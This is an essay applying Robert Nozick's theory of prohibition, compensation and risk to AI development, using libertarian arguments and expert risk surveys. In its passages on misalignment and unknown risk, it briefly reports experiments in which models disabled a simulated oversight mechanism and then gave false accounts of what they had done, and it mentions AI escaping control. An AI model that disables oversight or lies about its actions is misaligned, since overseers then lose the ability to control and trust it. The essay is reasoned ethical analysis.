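# Risk, Prohibition and Compensation: Nozick's Theory Applied to AI Development

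## What did Nozick say about acts that may harm people who never agreed to them?

Robert Nozick (1938–2002) was an American philosopher who spent most of his career at Harvard. His best-known book, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), defends a minimal state, which only protects people against violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. The book won a National Book Award in 1975 and made Nozick the leading philosophical defender of libertarianism, the view that individuals have strong rights over themselves and their property that governments, like everyone else, must respect.

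The fourth chapter, "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk", addresses a problem for anyone who believes in such rights. Almost everything people do, including driving, mining and running trains, puts somebody else at some risk. If rights forbid all risky acts, people can do very little, but if they forbid none, they don't protect anyone from a neighbour who is careless with explosives. Nozick asked when people may stop a risky act in advance, when they must allow it and accept compensation, and what they owe to the person they stop. The same questions now arise about AI development, where a few companies build systems that could hurt people who have no dealings with them. Nozick was not writing about AI, so applying his theory to it requires inferences that he did not make.

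### Rights as side constraints

Nozick held that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever good would come of it. He rejected what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", the view that we should minimise violations of rights. On pages 28 and 29 he imagined a mob, enraged by some crime, that is killing and burning its way through part of a town. Someone could calm the mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. Under a utilitarianism of rights he should do so, because one violation would prevent many, but Nozick held that he may not.

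Nozick's reason was that people are separate from one another. A man who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid worse pain later, so the man who suffers is also the one who benefits. When a society makes one member suffer for the good of the rest, the sufferer gets nothing back. Nozick thought people obscure this when they talk of "the overall social good", since no larger being exists whose gain could make up for that person's loss.

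These rights are also negative. They forbid people to attack or rob each other, but do not oblige anyone to rescue others. In a footnote on page 30, Nozick said he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints give way when the alternative is "catastrophic moral horror". So a follower of Nozick who wants to restrain AI developers cannot simply point to the size of the possible disaster, but has to show that the developers are doing something to people that they have a right not to undergo.

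### The boundary, and the price of crossing it

Nozick pictured a person's rights as a line around an area in "moral space". A boundary crossing is an act that enters this area, such as hitting someone or taking his car. Consent makes it permissible, which is why a boxer may do in the ring what would be assault outside it. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose account of natural rights Nozick built on, thought that nobody could authorise his own killing, because nobody had a right to kill himself. Nozick rejected this limit and held that a person may allow others to do anything to him, unless he has taken on an obligation to a third party not to (p. 58).

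Crossing someone's boundaries without their consent might be forbidden, or it might be allowed as long as the person who does it pays for the damage. On page 57, Nozick defines most of the terms he needs to discuss this question. Prohibiting an act means attaching a penalty to it beyond the duty to compensate its victims. For example, a law that makes people who take cars cover the owners' losses prohibits taking cars only if it also imposes a fine or a prison term. Full compensation is payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened.

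Nozick set compensation by what victims would lose if they took reasonable steps to limit the damage. Suppose smoke from a factory ruins $1,000 worth of a shopkeeper's stock, but he could have cut the damage to $200 by spending $100 to move the stock. The factory then owes him $300, the amount a prudent shopkeeper would have lost. Nozick passed over other difficulties ("Shamelessly", in his own word), including what the factory would owe if the stock had been about to spoil anyway.

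Market compensation, which Nozick introduced on page 65, is the price the victim would have agreed to in prior negotiation. It is usually more than full compensation, and much of his first argument for prohibition depends on the difference.

### Why a defender of the state needed a theory of risk

Nozick took up this question while describing how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. In his account, people with no government buy protection from private firms. Eventually two firms take opposite sides in a dispute between their clients. Either one firm wins such fights and takes over the loser's customers, or each comes to control its own territory, or they tire of fighting and set up a common court. In every case, nearly everyone in a given area ends up under one system. Nozick calls the firm, or federation of firms, that runs it the dominant protective agency.

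Nozick called the few people who never join the agency "independents." They go on enforcing their own rights. Suppose an independent decides by consulting tea leaves (Nozick's example, p. 88) that one of the agency's clients has robbed him, and sets out to punish the client. The client may well be innocent. The question is whether the agency may stop the independent.

An individualist anarchist answers that the agency may not stop the independent from punishing its client. Nozick had met the most prominent individualist anarchist, the economist Murray Rothbard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* traces his whole defense of the minimal state to that encounter. The anarchist argues that if the client really is the robber, the independent violates nobody's rights by punishing him, and the agency violates the independent's rights by interfering.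 The agency punishes people too, and it can't claim special authority, since Nozick himself insisted on page 89 that an agency has only the rights its clients have handed over to it.

The agency could wait, check afterwards whether the independent had made a mistake, and make him pay compensation if he had, but by then the client might be dead. So Nozick had to show that an ordinary person may forcibly stop an act because it *might* violate his rights, before anyone knows whether it would. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, the riskiness of the independent's methods is all the justification the agency needs. Nozick needs this step to justify the state, but the principle can hardly apply only to vigilantes, and AI developers are an obvious next case.

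### Why ever prohibit, and why not always?

On page 59, Nozick asked two opposing questions. Why prohibit any act if the person who does it compensates the victims? And why not prohibit every act that crosses someone's moral boundary without their prior consent?

Part of the answer to the first is simple. A system that relies on compensation must at least prohibit crossing a boundary and then dodging the bill, because some people will get away with it. Let *p* be the chance of catching the offender, *G* his gain if he escapes, *C* the compensation he must pay if he does not, *D* the distress of arrest and trial, and *E* the cost of finding and trying him, which also falls on him. By Nozick's reckoning on page 60, the prospect of paying will probably not deter him if

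*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

If the gain is $1,000 and the authorities catch one offender in five, the expected gain from escaping capture is $800, and being caught would have to cost the offender more than $4,000 to outweigh it. If it costs less, the law needs an additional penalty. This applies more to people who use AI systems to commit crimes anonymously than to the companies that build them, which are easy to find.

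It is harder to say what is wrong with crossing a boundary openly and paying full compensation. Nozick's first objection is that whoever crosses the boundary keeps all the gains from the exchange. Suppose a company wants to test drones over a farmer's field. It would pay up to $1,000 for permission, and the farmer would accept $600 or more. Any price in between would leave both better off, with a $400 gain divided between them. If the law lets the company fly without asking, provided it pays full compensation, it pays only $600. The farmer is exactly as well off as if the drones had never come, and the company keeps the whole $400. If the company had needed permission, the farmer might have held out for $800.

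Nozick objected on page 64 that nobody had given a reason why every exchange should take place at the price that suits the buyer best. He did not claim to know the fair price, and he doubted that anyone else did. The law could instead order market compensation, which would make the company pay the price the farmer would have negotiated. But the best way to discover that price is to let the two of them bargain, so the company may as well ask for the farmer's consent first.

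Suppose two collectors want a painting that its owner would sell for $600. The first, who values it at $1,000, takes it and leaves the owner $600. The second, who values it at $1,500, then takes it from the first and pays him full compensation of $1,000. The first collector has gained $400 by taking the painting first. Nozick wondered why such a middleman should receive anything. He also noticed that an owner who knew about the second collector would not think $600 made up for his loss, which makes it unclear what full compensation is.

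This is a decent argument against letting people cross boundaries and pay compensation later, but it is about who keeps the profit. It is strongest when the crossing is profitable and the victim could have been asked first. Nozick had further reasons for prohibition. His fear argument is that some acts frighten people even when they are sure of compensation. Some harms, most clearly death, may be uncompensable, meaning that no payment could make the victim whole. On page 71 he added that a person who crosses a boundary may owe more than he has, and that a system that allows crossings as long as compensation is paid "embodies the use of persons as means".

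Still, Nozick did not think every boundary crossing without consent should be prohibited. If the law punished accidental crossings too, even careful people could not be sure of avoiding punishment. Asking first is also sometimes impossible or extremely expensive. The person affected may be in a monastery under a vow of silence, or it may be certain that somebody will be harmed but finding out who would require a survey of the entire population. If an act is very valuable and its benefits can cover compensation for the harm, a ban would forfeit that value.

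Nozick also refused to let efficiency settle the matter. A rule that allowed any unfeared boundary crossing whenever getting consent cost slightly more than paying compensation afterwards would permit crossings for trivial gains. Allowing them only when the benefits are "great enough" doesn't help unless someone can decide what is great enough. He rightly conceded on page 73 that his considerations "do not yet triangulate a solution in all its detail". They are reasons for or against allowing a crossing, and the chapter doesn't turn them into a rule.

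Some readers think Nozick conceded too much here. Lawyers distinguish a claim protected by a *property rule*, where others need the holder's permission, from one protected by a *liability rule*, where others may act without permission if they compensate the holder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Nozick presumes in this chapter that rights in themselves have only liability-rule protection, and that they gain property-rule protection where adequate compensation is impossible or impractical. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim, on page 31, that nobody may use a person for other ends "without their consent", and with his later chapter on property, which centers on the owner's right to choose.

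Nozick saw some of this tension himself. He raised the concern about using persons as means and counted it as a reason to prohibit such acts. His theory still permits crossing people's boundaries without asking, but only when people do not fear the act, money can repair the damage, and asking first is impossible or very costly. It is doubtful that training a powerful AI system could meet these conditions.

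### Three ways to treat a risky act

So far the crossings have been certain to happen. A risky act may cross nobody's boundary at all, and Nozick admitted on page 75 that nobody in the natural-rights tradition had drawn a precise line for such cases. He set out three ways of treating an act of this kind:

1. Prohibit it, and punish anyone who does it, even if he would have paid for any damage and even if no damage occurs.
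2. Permit it, provided that he compensates the people whose boundaries he actually crosses.
3. Permit it, provided that he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, whether or not any harm comes to them.

Paying only the victims of a risk and paying everyone exposed to it can have similar results. Suppose a thousand people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50,000. If the person who imposes the risk must pay only victims, he can expect to pay $50,000 to one of them. If he must pay everyone exposed, he might give each person $50, for the same total. Nozick pointed out (p. 76) that the thousand could then pool their money and give it to whoever suffers the loss.

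Compensating everyone exposed to a risk and compensating only those it harms rest on different ideas of what the wrong is. Paying everyone exposed makes sense if imposing a risk is already a boundary crossing, perhaps because people know about the risk and fear it. Nozick thought this was the fairest arrangement, but he saw that measuring every risk and making every payment would be very expensive. Paying only the victims would cost far less to administer.

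The same categories can be applied to AI policies, though Nozick did not do so himself. A criminal ban on training some class of model is prohibition. A law that makes developers pay for the injuries their systems cause follows the rule of compensating victims. Paying everyone exposed to the risk is the rarest proposal. *apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on ai*, a post by the user So8res on the forum LessWrong, argues from libertarian premises that if the harm is everyone's death, individuals have to be paid beforehand.

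### Which AI risks are boundary crossings?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared with guidance from more than a hundred experts, sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. A follower of Nozick would be interested in most of the first two groups but little of the third.

In cases of misuse, someone other than the developer crosses the victim's boundary. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. When someone uses a model to attack others, the attacker violates the victims' rights. The developer contributes by making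 the attack easier or more likely, but it takes further argument to show that this wrongs anyone.

Accidents are more familiar. Models invent facts, write faulty code and give bad advice. The danger grows when they act as agents, because a human has less chance to step in before they do damage.

The third kind of risk is that a system acts against its developer's intentions, which researchers call misalignment. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In other tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. In the extreme case, called loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

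The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems were not capable of this, but its evidence stops before December 2025. It also says that the length of task agents can carry out doubles every seven months, so the judgement will have become outdated quickly. Misalignment is an odd case in Nozick's terms because no person means to cross anyone's boundary. It fits most naturally if we treat the developer as imposing a risk, much like the owner of a dangerous animal.

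Nozick's theory treats lost jobs differently. By one estimate in the same report, AI could affect the tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and some people will be much worse off. But Nozick wrote in a footnote on page 67 that making others worse off is not enough to raise the question of prohibiting an act. The act must cross the boundary of someone's rights. On page 178 he gave the example of a seller who loses out to a new competitor. An illustrator whose clients switch to an image generator is in the same position. She had no right to their business, so the company has not wronged her unless it took something that was hers.

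One commenter on *apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on ai* thinks this defeats the whole approach. He imagines AI systems that gradually get better than people at everything, take all the jobs and outbid humans for every resource, and he says that on libertarian principles the losers have no complaint. He is right about the jobs, at least on Nozick's view, but too quick about the resources. Nozick attached a condition to all property, adapted from Locke, that nobody may hold things in a way that leaves others worse off than if they were still free to use them. The owner of the last water hole in a desert, for example, may not charge whatever he likes. An economy in which machines, or their owners, held all the land and energy and left everyone else with nothing would seem to break that condition. But the condition demands very little. Nozick expected that free markets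 would never actually violate it, and someone who has lost a career is still well above the minimum it guarantees.

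## How likely must a harm be before risking it violates someone's rights?

AI misuse, accidents and misaligned systems can kill people who never agreed to the risk, but most models cause no deaths. A follower of Nozick who wants to stop a developer in advance therefore has to say how probable a rights violation must be before risking it is itself a violation. Nozick knew of no such threshold, and found it "difficult to imagine a principled way" for the natural-rights tradition to set one (p. 75).

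### The penny problem

One could pick a single probability, say one in a thousand, and hold that any act with a higher chance of violating someone's rights already violates them. But that treats a broken finger and a death alike, so Nozick considered a cutoff that falls as the harm gets worse. Let *p* be the probability of the harm and *H* its size. The act violates a person's rights if its expected harm to him reaches some fixed value *T*:

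*p* × *H* ≥ *T*.

*T* is hard to choose. The obvious candidate is the smallest harm that violates someone's rights when it is certain to happen. But in the natural-rights tradition, even stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so *T* can be no higher than a penny.

Nozick did not do this arithmetic himself. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion risk of death has an expected harm of one cent. That meets the limit, so every act that exposes someone to that much risk violates his rights. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, imagined a man who drives in the country on Sundays for pleasure and so exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected harm to Jones is $10, a thousand times the limit, so under this rule nobody may drive. A lower value hardly helps, since the drive would still violate Jones's rights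 if his life were valued at only $10,000.

Raising *T* causes the opposite problem. A cutoff of $11 would permit the drive, but a pickpocket who takes $9 would then violate nobody's rights. Keeping the one-cent cutoff for harms that are certain, and using $11 only for risks, leads to a similar problem. Suppose a thief writes a program that will take $9 from a stranger's account tomorrow unless a coin comes up heads twenty times in a row. The expected harm is just under $9, so under this rule he has done nothing wrong until the money is gone, and nobody may stop him before then.

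Nozick suggested in a footnote on page 75 that it may be a mistake to start from probabilities, because any line between zero and one will look arbitrary. A better theory would start from a consideration "perpendicular" to probability, and might well forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He knew of no satisfactory theory like this. Other philosophers and libertarians have proposed several candidates. Training and releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI systems of its day, is a hard test for all of them.

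### Waiting for an overt act

Rothbard, the anarchist whose arguments had prompted Nozick's defense of the state, did not use probabilities to decide when force is justified. In Mises Daily's *The Right to Self-Defense*, an excerpt from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, he insists that people may use force only against an invasion of person or property that has begun or is directly threatened. The threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" and take the form of an overt act. Whoever uses force must prove that the aggression has begun. He warns against the reasoning of Prohibition's supporters, who argued that drinkers are more likely to commit crimes, which made a ban on alcohol look like self-defense. By the same reasoning, he says, a government could force everyone to take vitamins because a lack of them makes people irritable and irritable people commit more crimes.

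Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, gave the test more detail. Under his version, Smith may shoot first if Jones points a gun at him, but not if Jones only frowns at him from across the street, however sincerely Smith fears an attack. Rothbard quoted the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who wrote that the act must go beyond "mere preparation" and be "more than 'risky'".

By this test, training a frontier model is not aggression, because the company is only running calculations on its own property with chips it bought. Releasing the model is not aggression either, since the company only sells a service to willing customers. If a customer uses the model to build a weapon, the customer is the aggressor. In the Mises Daily excerpt, Rothbard does not blame a man who urges a crowd to burn and kill, because each rioter decides for himself. By the same reasoning, he would be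 unlikely to blame a company whose safeguards were too weak.

Some victims would have a claim afterwards under Rothbard's view, since he favoured strict liability, which requires a person who injures another to pay however careful he was. In an 1896 case, a storekeeper facing a riot shot a plainclothes policeman who was coming to help him. The jury found for the policeman, and Rothbard thought it was right. If an AI agent's acts count as its developer's own, the developer would likewise have to pay for the damage the agent causes, even after taking every precaution.

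Rothbard anticipated the complaint that his rule leaves people in too much danger. He replied that making people wait for an attacker to act also protects harmless people from frightened neighbours. He thought the law could only shift risk from one person to another, not reduce the total, because risk is subjective and nobody can measure it or add it up. In his view, courts should do nothing when it is unclear whether someone is an aggressor.

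Rothbard is right that force against supposed threats has victims too, and an AI company that the authorities shut down by mistake would be one. His claim about measurement is harder to believe, because on the next page he allows people to pool their risks through insurance, and insurers stay in business by measuring risks.

His test also depends on a gap between the overt act and the injury. When a gunman takes aim, his target has a moment to respond, but with AI there may be no such moment. Once a system has copied itself beyond anyone's reach, or a terrorist has released a virus that a model helped him design, an overt act has certainly occurred, but force against the developer comes too late to prevent the injury.

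Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that theories of natural rights in Locke's tradition are too strict about pollution and may be too lax about unwanted risks that never end in damage. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* also objects to the strictness, arguing that if people have full rights over their own skin, nobody may light a fire without the consent of everyone it might affect.

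Suppose a company trains an AI model in a data center with its own gas turbine. Soot from the turbine dirties a neighbour's washing, which violates his rights. The model has a one-in-twenty chance of killing him but happens not to. On a theory that counts only actual damage, the company has wronged him by dirtying his washing but not by risking his life. Railton thought this laxity should especially trouble people who, like Nozick, see natural rights as an expression of respect for persons.

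### Aggression without a number

Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, defends a looser version of Rothbard's test. He argues that people may defend themselves against what we would ordinarily call an aggressive action, and he refuses to define aggression by any probability of a boundary crossing. He sees a difference in kind between an armed robber trying to enter a house and a group of known robbers meeting for pizza. Their meeting may make a robbery more likely, but they haven't started one. A householder facing the armed robber can't be certain that the gun is real or loaded, but can still reasonably judge that an attack has begun.

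This matches common sense about robbers. But Warren admits in a footnote that his notion would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, and training a frontier model most resembles a dangerous experiment. The developer wishes nobody harm and is not attacking anyone.

In another footnote Warren says that it would be all right to kill a mad scientist to save the world, and he expects the notion of aggression to explain why. Whether this reasoning extends to AI developers depends on what makes the scientist an aggressor. No AI company is in his position if what makes him one is that he wants to destroy the world. But some developers might qualify if it is enough that he knows his machine may well destroy the world and switches it on anyway. Someone would then have to decide how likely destruction must be for him to count as an aggressor, which is the kind of decision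 Warren wanted to avoid.

The intruder's gun raises another difficulty. Warren separates doubt about the facts, such as whether the gun is loaded, from acts that merely raise the probability of harm, such as dinner among robbers. A trained model either has a tendency to deceive people and resist control or it doesn't, and nobody is sure which, so this case is closer to doubt about the gun. Warren could reply that pointing a gun at someone is hostile whether or not it is loaded, while offering a product for sale is not. I think that reply works for the act of release itself, but it depends entirely on hostility, and the most worrying AI risks involve no hostility on the developer's part.

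Long before Warren wrote, Rabinowitz (1978), in a doctoral thesis on Nozick titled *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, used the term "non-aggressive risky acts" for acts that have a legitimate purpose but create a risk of harm to others, such as driving. Rabinowitz thought Nozick went wrong by judging each of these acts in isolation, as something one person does to another. In ordinary life everyone both creates and bears risks, so he wanted public rules about who may do what, and democratic principles for deciding who makes those rules.

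That reasoning makes sense for roads because most people whom a car might hit also drive or ride in cars, so they get something in return for the danger. Billions of people may also benefit from AI, but only a few companies train frontier models, and the rest of the world bears the risk without imposing a similar risk on those companies.

### A right against risk itself

In contrast to Rothbard, McCarthy held that people have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them, however small. He called this claim the Risk Thesis. It seems to bring back the penny problem, since every driver now infringes the rights of everyone he passes. Drawing on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, McCarthy answers that infringing a right can be permissible. Suppose a man will die without a drug, and his neighbour, who is away, has plenty of it. He may take some, though it isn't his, and he owes his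 neighbour compensation afterwards. He could not take it just for a little pleasure, or if the neighbour needed it to stay alive.

So how much good an act must do to be justified depends on how much it burdens the person whose right it infringes. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm, as in Nozick's formula, but he sets no cutoff. The Sunday drive burdens Jones so little that the driver's pleasure justifies it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a badly injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation without his consent is normally wrong, whatever good would come of it.

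Intentions may matter as well as expected harm. Many people would object if the Sunday driver stayed at home and instead played Russian roulette on Jones, with one bullet and a million chambers, even though Jones would be in no more danger. McCarthy suggests that they are responding to the driver's intentions, since it is worse to aim at a bad outcome than merely to foresee it. This distinction would favor AI developers, who foresee that their models may harm people but do not aim to endanger them.

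McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, had already dismissed the idea of a right against risk. He argued that if we can't say how risky an act must be before it violates the right not to have one's arm broken, we will have the same difficulty with a right against the *risk* of a broken arm. McCarthy avoids this objection as stated, because on his view every risk infringes the right. But he still has to say how much good is enough to justify a risk, and he admits that he leaves a lot of this to intuition. The difficulty therefore returns in another form, as McKerlie predicted, but I think the new form is an improvement, because it is easier to argue about whether a benefit justifies a danger than about whether one in a million is the right threshold.

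McKerlie thought that Nozick's own puzzle about risk could be solved, but that the real problem is more fundamental. Under a theory of rights, whether an act is permissible depends on the claims of individuals, so an act may be allowed because each person's share of the risk is tiny, no matter how many people share it. One of his examples involves a group of farmers and the dumping of chemical waste. If the farmers transferred their land to a single owner, that owner's rights would forbid the dumping, but McKerlie found the dumping objectionable even without the transfer.

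McCarthy reworked the example. Smith can dump a noxious chemical in a pond, which gives his neighbour Bloggs a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, or in a river, which gives a million people a one-in-a-million chance each. Using the pond can be expected to kill far fewer people. Yet if people had a right only against "high" risks, and 1 in 100,000 counted as high but one in a million did not, using the pond would infringe Bloggs's rights while using the river would infringe nobody's. McCarthy concludes that small risks infringe rights too, and that a million small infringements can combine into a strong objection, though he concedes that nobody has a clear account of how.

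A catastrophe from AI would be like the river on a much larger scale. Suppose that releasing a certain model carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each person is in no more danger than Jones is from one Sunday drive, but with eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. If we consider each person separately, the developer may release the model for fun, but if the burdens combine, it needs a very good reason. A model that is likely to cure diseases might provide one. But if the chance of killing everyone is one in a thousand and we value a life at $10 million, the burden on each person is $10,000. Simply adding these burdens gives a total of $80 trillion, which the benefits would have to outweigh.

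A follower of Nozick can't simply adopt McCarthy's theory, because it lets a large enough gain to some people justify infringing the rights of others, which side constraints exist to prevent. Warren also objects strongly to any theory of rights that weighs goods and harms in this way. Still, Nozick himself came close to this kind of weighing. On page 74 he observed that mining and running trains can endanger passers-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers. He suggested that a society might permit the trains and prohibit the game because only the trains are valuable enough.

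*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) is closer to what Nozick asked for in his footnote. It proposes distinguishing risk in the sense of probability from risk in a sense tied to what is normal. This could explain why a sober driver wrongs nobody by driving, since he would kill someone only if something abnormal happened, such as a brake failure. The idea is hard to apply to frontier models because the technology changes so fast that nobody has much experience of what is normal.

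### When nobody knows the probability

The probabilities in these examples are invented. Nobody has real ones for the worst AI risks, because no one can calculate a rate from how often frontier models have escaped control in the past. Nozick faced a similar problem with independents such as the reader of tea leaves. He allowed the dominant protective agency to stop an independent from punishing its clients if his method is too risky or simply isn't "known not to be risky" (p. 88). He later repeated that the agency will forbid any procedure "about which insufficient information is available" (p. 102).

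Warren objects that an unknown danger differs from a known one, and that an agency with the power to forbid the unknown could forbid almost anything. Nozick's principle would indeed be disastrous as a general rule, because nobody knows that the first aircraft or vaccine is safe until somebody tries it.

Nozick's remarks about unknown risks give less support to a ban on untested AI than they seem to, because he was writing about punishment. Beating a man or locking him up crosses his boundary, and only his guilt can excuse it, so it is fair to ask the punisher for evidence that his method picks out the guilty. Training a model does not, on its face, cross anyone's boundary. The people who would stop the developer are the ones who want to use force, so they need to provide the evidence.

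A developer is still not entirely free to impose a risk just because its probability is unknown. If only known risks counted, a company could protect itself by never testing its models, and the most careless developer would have the strongest rights. There is also some evidence of danger already, such as the experiments in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. These experiments don't establish a probability of catastrophe, but they make the demand for more information seem less like superstition about new things and more like a reasonable response to warning signs.

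### What 272 experts believed

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to supply some numbers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

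The researchers divided AI risks into 24 kinds, and the experts rated only those they knew something about. For each kind, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would take no additional measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy and privacy.

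These are the average chances of catastrophe that the experts gave for some of the most serious risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks came out at 10% or more. Even with pragmatic efforts, none fell below 5%.

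Saeri and colleagues give several reasons to treat their survey results with caution. Their experts study AI risk but have no record as forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and these respondents rated the dangers they work on. About 79% of them came from Europe or North America. The harm scale is also rough, since it puts permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters, in one case 800 million deaths.

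This disagreement matters less for a theory of rights than one might expect. A 21% chance of exactly a million deaths, spread evenly over eight billion people, gives each person about a 1 in 38,000 risk of dying. If we assume 800 million deaths for the forecasters' figures, a 0.35% chance gives each person a risk of about 1 in 2,900, and a 0.01% chance gives 1 in 100,000. The forecasters think a disaster is much less likely, but they had a much bigger one in mind. Even at their lowest figure, everyone on Earth faces as much risk as Bloggs does from the chemical in his pond, and ten thousand times more than the penny cutoff would allow. So it is hard to argue that the risk is too small for rights to be at stake, unless one thinks the forecasters are badly wrong too.

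We can't use the estimates to decide where to set the threshold, though, and many of the catastrophes in the survey would violate nobody's rights in Nozick's sense. The survey put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11% even with pragmatic efforts, yet an industry could lose $100 billion to fair competition without being wronged. A follower of Nozick would want separate figures for deaths, injuries, theft and fraud, but the survey combines them with everything else.

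The figures also cover everything anyone does with AI over five years, whereas people hold rights against particular others who do particular things. A 21% chance of catastrophe for the world as a whole does not mean that any single release carries that chance, and how to treat many developers' small shares of a large risk is a separate problem. To apply Nozick's formula to one company, we would need to know how much its model, with its safeguards, adds to each person's chance of being killed or injured. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts that, and probably few of them could have answered.

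## Is public fear of AI a ground for prohibiting it?

Nobody can yet say how much a particular AI model adds to anyone's chance of dying. It is much easier to find out how many people are afraid of AI. Nozick thought fear was a reason to prohibit some acts, even if the people who did them would pay for all the damage.

### The broken arm

On page 66, Nozick imagined that X hears that Y slipped outside somebody's house, broke his arm and collected $2,000 in damages. X thinks Y was lucky, because $2,000 completely covers a broken arm. Then someone tells X that he may break X's arm in the next month and will pay $2,000 if he does. X does not feel lucky, and spends the month on edge, jumping at noises behind him.

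A law that permitted assault as long as the attacker paid would put everyone in X's position. The law could make attackers pay for the fear as well as the injury, but Nozick saw two problems. First, the victim is afraid because the law allows assault, not because of this particular attacker, so it is unclear why that attacker should pay for the fear. Second, most of the frightened people never become victims, so they have no attacker to collect from. Suppose 1,000 people live under such a law, each person's fear would take $50 to compensate, and attackers injure ten of them. Even if those ten receive full payment for their injuries and fear, the other 990 get none of the $49,500 needed to compensate them for their fear.

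Nozick used the term "public wrongs" for acts that people fear even when they know they will be fully compensated. He concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in stopping these acts altogether. People do not fear a private wrong if they are sure of compensation, so compensating the injured person is enough. For example, if Nozick knew that someone might take his car next month and pay him for the loss and inconvenience, he would not spend the month worrying.

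Attackers might try to avoid causing general fear by paying their victims at once and bribing them to keep quiet. Nozick answered that people would still know the law allowed assault, and without reports they could not estimate their own chances of being attacked.

Many AI failures look like private wrongs. If a coding agent deletes a shop's sales records and the developer pays for the loss, other shopkeepers have little to fear. An AI-assisted attack on a city's water supply would be a public wrong, because people would be afraid to drink the water even if they were promised compensation.

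### Where the argument stops

A fear counts toward prohibiting an act only if the act would cross someone's boundary, so the fear of losing work to a machine does not count. Nozick added that we can't reasonably restrict other people to protect someone from his fear of himself (p. 68). A man who worries that he will come to depend on a chatbot for companionship can make a contract that stops him from using it, but his worry is no reason to forbid the company to offer it.

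This condition also makes the argument harder to use against AI developers. Assault always crosses a boundary, but training or releasing a model only creates a risk that something will. To apply the argument to developers, a follower of Nozick needs his tentative suggestion on page 76 that imposing a risk may itself cross a boundary, perhaps because people fear it. Fear would then both help make the risk a boundary crossing and be the reason to prohibit it. This is not quite circular, because people must still fear something that would violate their rights, such as an attack. But anyone who rejects the suggestion can't use the argument against a developer whose models have not hurt anyone.

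Nozick also assumed that requiring attackers to compensate their victims would not deter enough attacks to stop people being afraid. He wrote on page 69 that the argument from fear would fail if compensation did deter enough of them. For ordinary AI accidents it might well fail, because large developers are easy to find and have a strong incentive to avoid large payouts. But a developer's liability does not deter a terrorist who uses its model. A ban also has to reduce fear, and Nozick noted that people stay afraid if attacks are common despite being illegal. If one country banned frontier training while others continued, its citizens might be almost as frightened as before.

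X's fear is strange, since the compensation would leave him no worse off. Nozick imagined offering him $500 more than full compensation for a broken arm, and having a machine break it so that nothing worse could happen. X would still be afraid. Nozick's explanation was that fear attaches to parts of a package, whatever the person thinks of the whole, and so is not "a global emotion".

This helps to explain why people can use AI every day and still fear it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users surveyed said they were worried about AI. The same point also gives a reason to hesitate before banning anything. A patient may fear AI and still want the medicines it could help discover, and a ban would deny her those medicines to spare her the fear.

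Human extinction is different, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Nozick dealt separately with harms that no payment can repair, so his case for prohibiting them does not depend on fear. The fear argument also covers people who spend years afraid of a catastrophe that never happens and are never compensated for that fear.

Nozick's last worry was that fear might depend on upbringing. If people who grew up among random attacks learned to tolerate them, then fear would not be "a very deep explanation" of why we prohibit assault. In an endnote he considered whether society could remove any particular fear but not all fears at once. He also wondered whether some fears are too irrational for policy to accommodate, though he thought it would be hard to say this of the fear of bodily harm.

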